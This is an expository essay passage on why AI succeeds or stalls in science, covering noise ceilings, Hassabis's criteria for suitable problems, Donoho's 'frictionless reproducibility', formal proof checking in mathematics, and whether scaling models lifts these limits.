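Measurement noise limits how accurately any model can predict, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. If noise makes up 40% of the variance in the target variable, no model can exceed an R² of 0.6, except by luck on a small test set. A linear model with an R² of 0.55 would then capture 92% of the predictable variance, and a deep network could add at most 0.05. If noise made up only 5% of the variance, a network could improve on the same linear model's R² by up to 0.40.

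Researchers can estimate the ceiling by measuring the same samples twice. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the correlation between the two sets of measurements equals the ceiling, 0.6 in this example. Better measurements can raise the ceiling. Averaging four repeats cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the ceiling to about 0.86. The linear model's score would rise to about 0.79 with no change in its predictions, a larger gain than any new model could have achieved on the original data.

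A low score does not by itself show that prediction has reached its limit. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that entrants in the 2017 contest on children's life outcomes submitted 160 models based on a survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Data from more families or better questions might raise these scores even if the measurement noise stayed the same.

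The noise ceiling explains some of the disappointing results in biology. When Cole and colleagues estimated it for gene perturbations, their best network reached it in two of four cell types, so a larger model could not score higher on the same measure in those two. The failures on fluids had another cause, since the training data came from simulations with almost no noise. The standard programs for fluids were already fast and accurate, which left the networks little to improve.

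Speech and image recognition had much more room for improvement. On both Switchboard and ImageNet, the older methods made four to five times as many errors as careful people did. High accuracy was therefore possible on both problems, but the existing methods fell far short of it. A scientist can check for this combination before training a model.

### A search space, an objective and enough data

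Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, listed what makes a problem suitable for AI:

- a massive space of possible combinations to search;
- a clear objective to optimise;
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both.

Go has about 10^170 possible positions, and a typical protein has perhaps 10^300 possible shapes. In both cases a network learned which possibilities were plausible, leaving few to consider. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis estimates that the roughly 150,000 known protein structures were "just about enough data".

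Speech recognition fits the list of criteria well, since a recogniser searches an enormous number of word sequences. An ImageNet classifier chooses among only 1,000 labels, so a huge search space cannot be necessary. The need for a clear objective fits the dispute over gene-perturbation prediction, where researchers could not agree on a score that separated good predictions from uninformative ones. Fluid equations count against the list because they have a clear objective and accurate simulators, yet learned solvers still lost to better standard programs. The criteria do not include the quality of the existing method.

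Hassabis drew up his list of criteria after his successes, and his company also selects problems whose solution would open up new research. The company's record therefore cannot show how often problems that meet the criteria are solvable.

### Donoho's frictionless reproducibility

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho gives most of the credit to the way researchers work. He says that progress speeds up when a field has shared data, shared code that anyone can re-run, and a common task with a public ranking. He calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility" and thinks that a field missing any one of the three is held back. Exploratory data analysis often has data and code but no defined task. The million-dollar Netflix contest had data and a task but did not require entrants to share their code. Much clinical research has a task but keeps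 its patient data private.

Donoho goes further, arguing that other methods could have produced many of the same advances if they had attracted the same investment. He cites later work in which a design that was more explainable and needed much less computation matched AlexNet's gain. Early speech results give him some support, since Gaussian systems, helped by shared tests, more than halved the error on telephone conversations in the late 1990s.

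Several facts count against the stronger claim. Progress on telephone speech then slowed even though the shared tests continued, and resumed when researchers changed the method. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, every team had the same data and task, and the one deep network, AlexNet, won by about ten percentage points. The later design that matched AlexNet shows that another method could have won, but its inventors had years of hindsight. Base calling also improved greatly without a common contest.

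Shared practices also cannot add information that the data lack. Every entry in the contest to predict life outcomes did poorly, despite the common dataset and metric. Donoho's account better explains how quickly a field reaches the accuracy its data allow than how high that accuracy can be.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a useful test of these theories because it looks unlike speech or photographs. In the 2026 interview, Hassabis cited a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as his example of progress. Within months, AI systems were also solving open problems in research mathematics.

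Hassabis's criteria fit this success best. There are too many possible sequences of proof steps to list, but a program such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line. A system can therefore generate proofs and learn from which ones pass, without waiting for experiments or dealing with measurement noise. Hassabis says that the Olympiad model put each problem into a formal language and revised its proof until it was verifiably correct.

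The theory of small parts predicts much less about proofs, because a proof can be easy to check and very hard to find. Donoho's account fits the checking of proofs better than their discovery. Anyone can repeat the check, but a checked proof shows that a result is right, not how the system found it.

A proof checker cannot show whether a theorem was worth proving, and Hassabis says the hardest part of science is asking the right question. Most sciences also have no equivalent of a proof checker. To find out whether a predicted drug works, a biologist has to test it, which can take months or years.

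### Whether larger models remove the limits

Hassabis doubts that the limits are permanent. In his Nobel lecture he conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He argues that cells, mountains and planetary orbits have lasted because their structure is stable, and that a network can probably learn such structure. Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods do best in the long run as computing gets cheaper, leads to a similar expectation.

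Researchers have found ways around several of the limits described so far. Deep networks at first predicted protein contacts no better than a shallow one, and tree-based models beat neural networks on small tables until researchers pretrained networks on artificial tables. DINOv3 did well on chest X-rays and CT scans without training on medical images. In each case the obstacle was a shortage of training examples or an unsuitable design.

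Increasing model size alone has worked less reliably. Larger versions of DINOv3 were not reliably better on medical images, and most ImageNet designs of recent years brought little improvement on four of the six practical datasets that Fang and colleagues tested. Hassabis calls it "an open empirical question" whether scaling up today's models would be enough for general AI.

A noise ceiling rises when someone measures more precisely or records a cause that the old data left out, but not when the model grows. The cryptographic result sets another limit, though ciphers, unlike nature, are designed to hide their patterns. The conjecture is also hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little data or too small a model.

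Rerunning old contests with newer models would offer a partial test. If researchers ran 2026 models on the life-outcomes data from 2017 and the best score for school grades stayed near 0.19, that would suggest that the survey or chance in people's lives had limited the predictions. A large rise would show that the earlier models had been the problem, provided that the answers had not leaked into the new models' training data.
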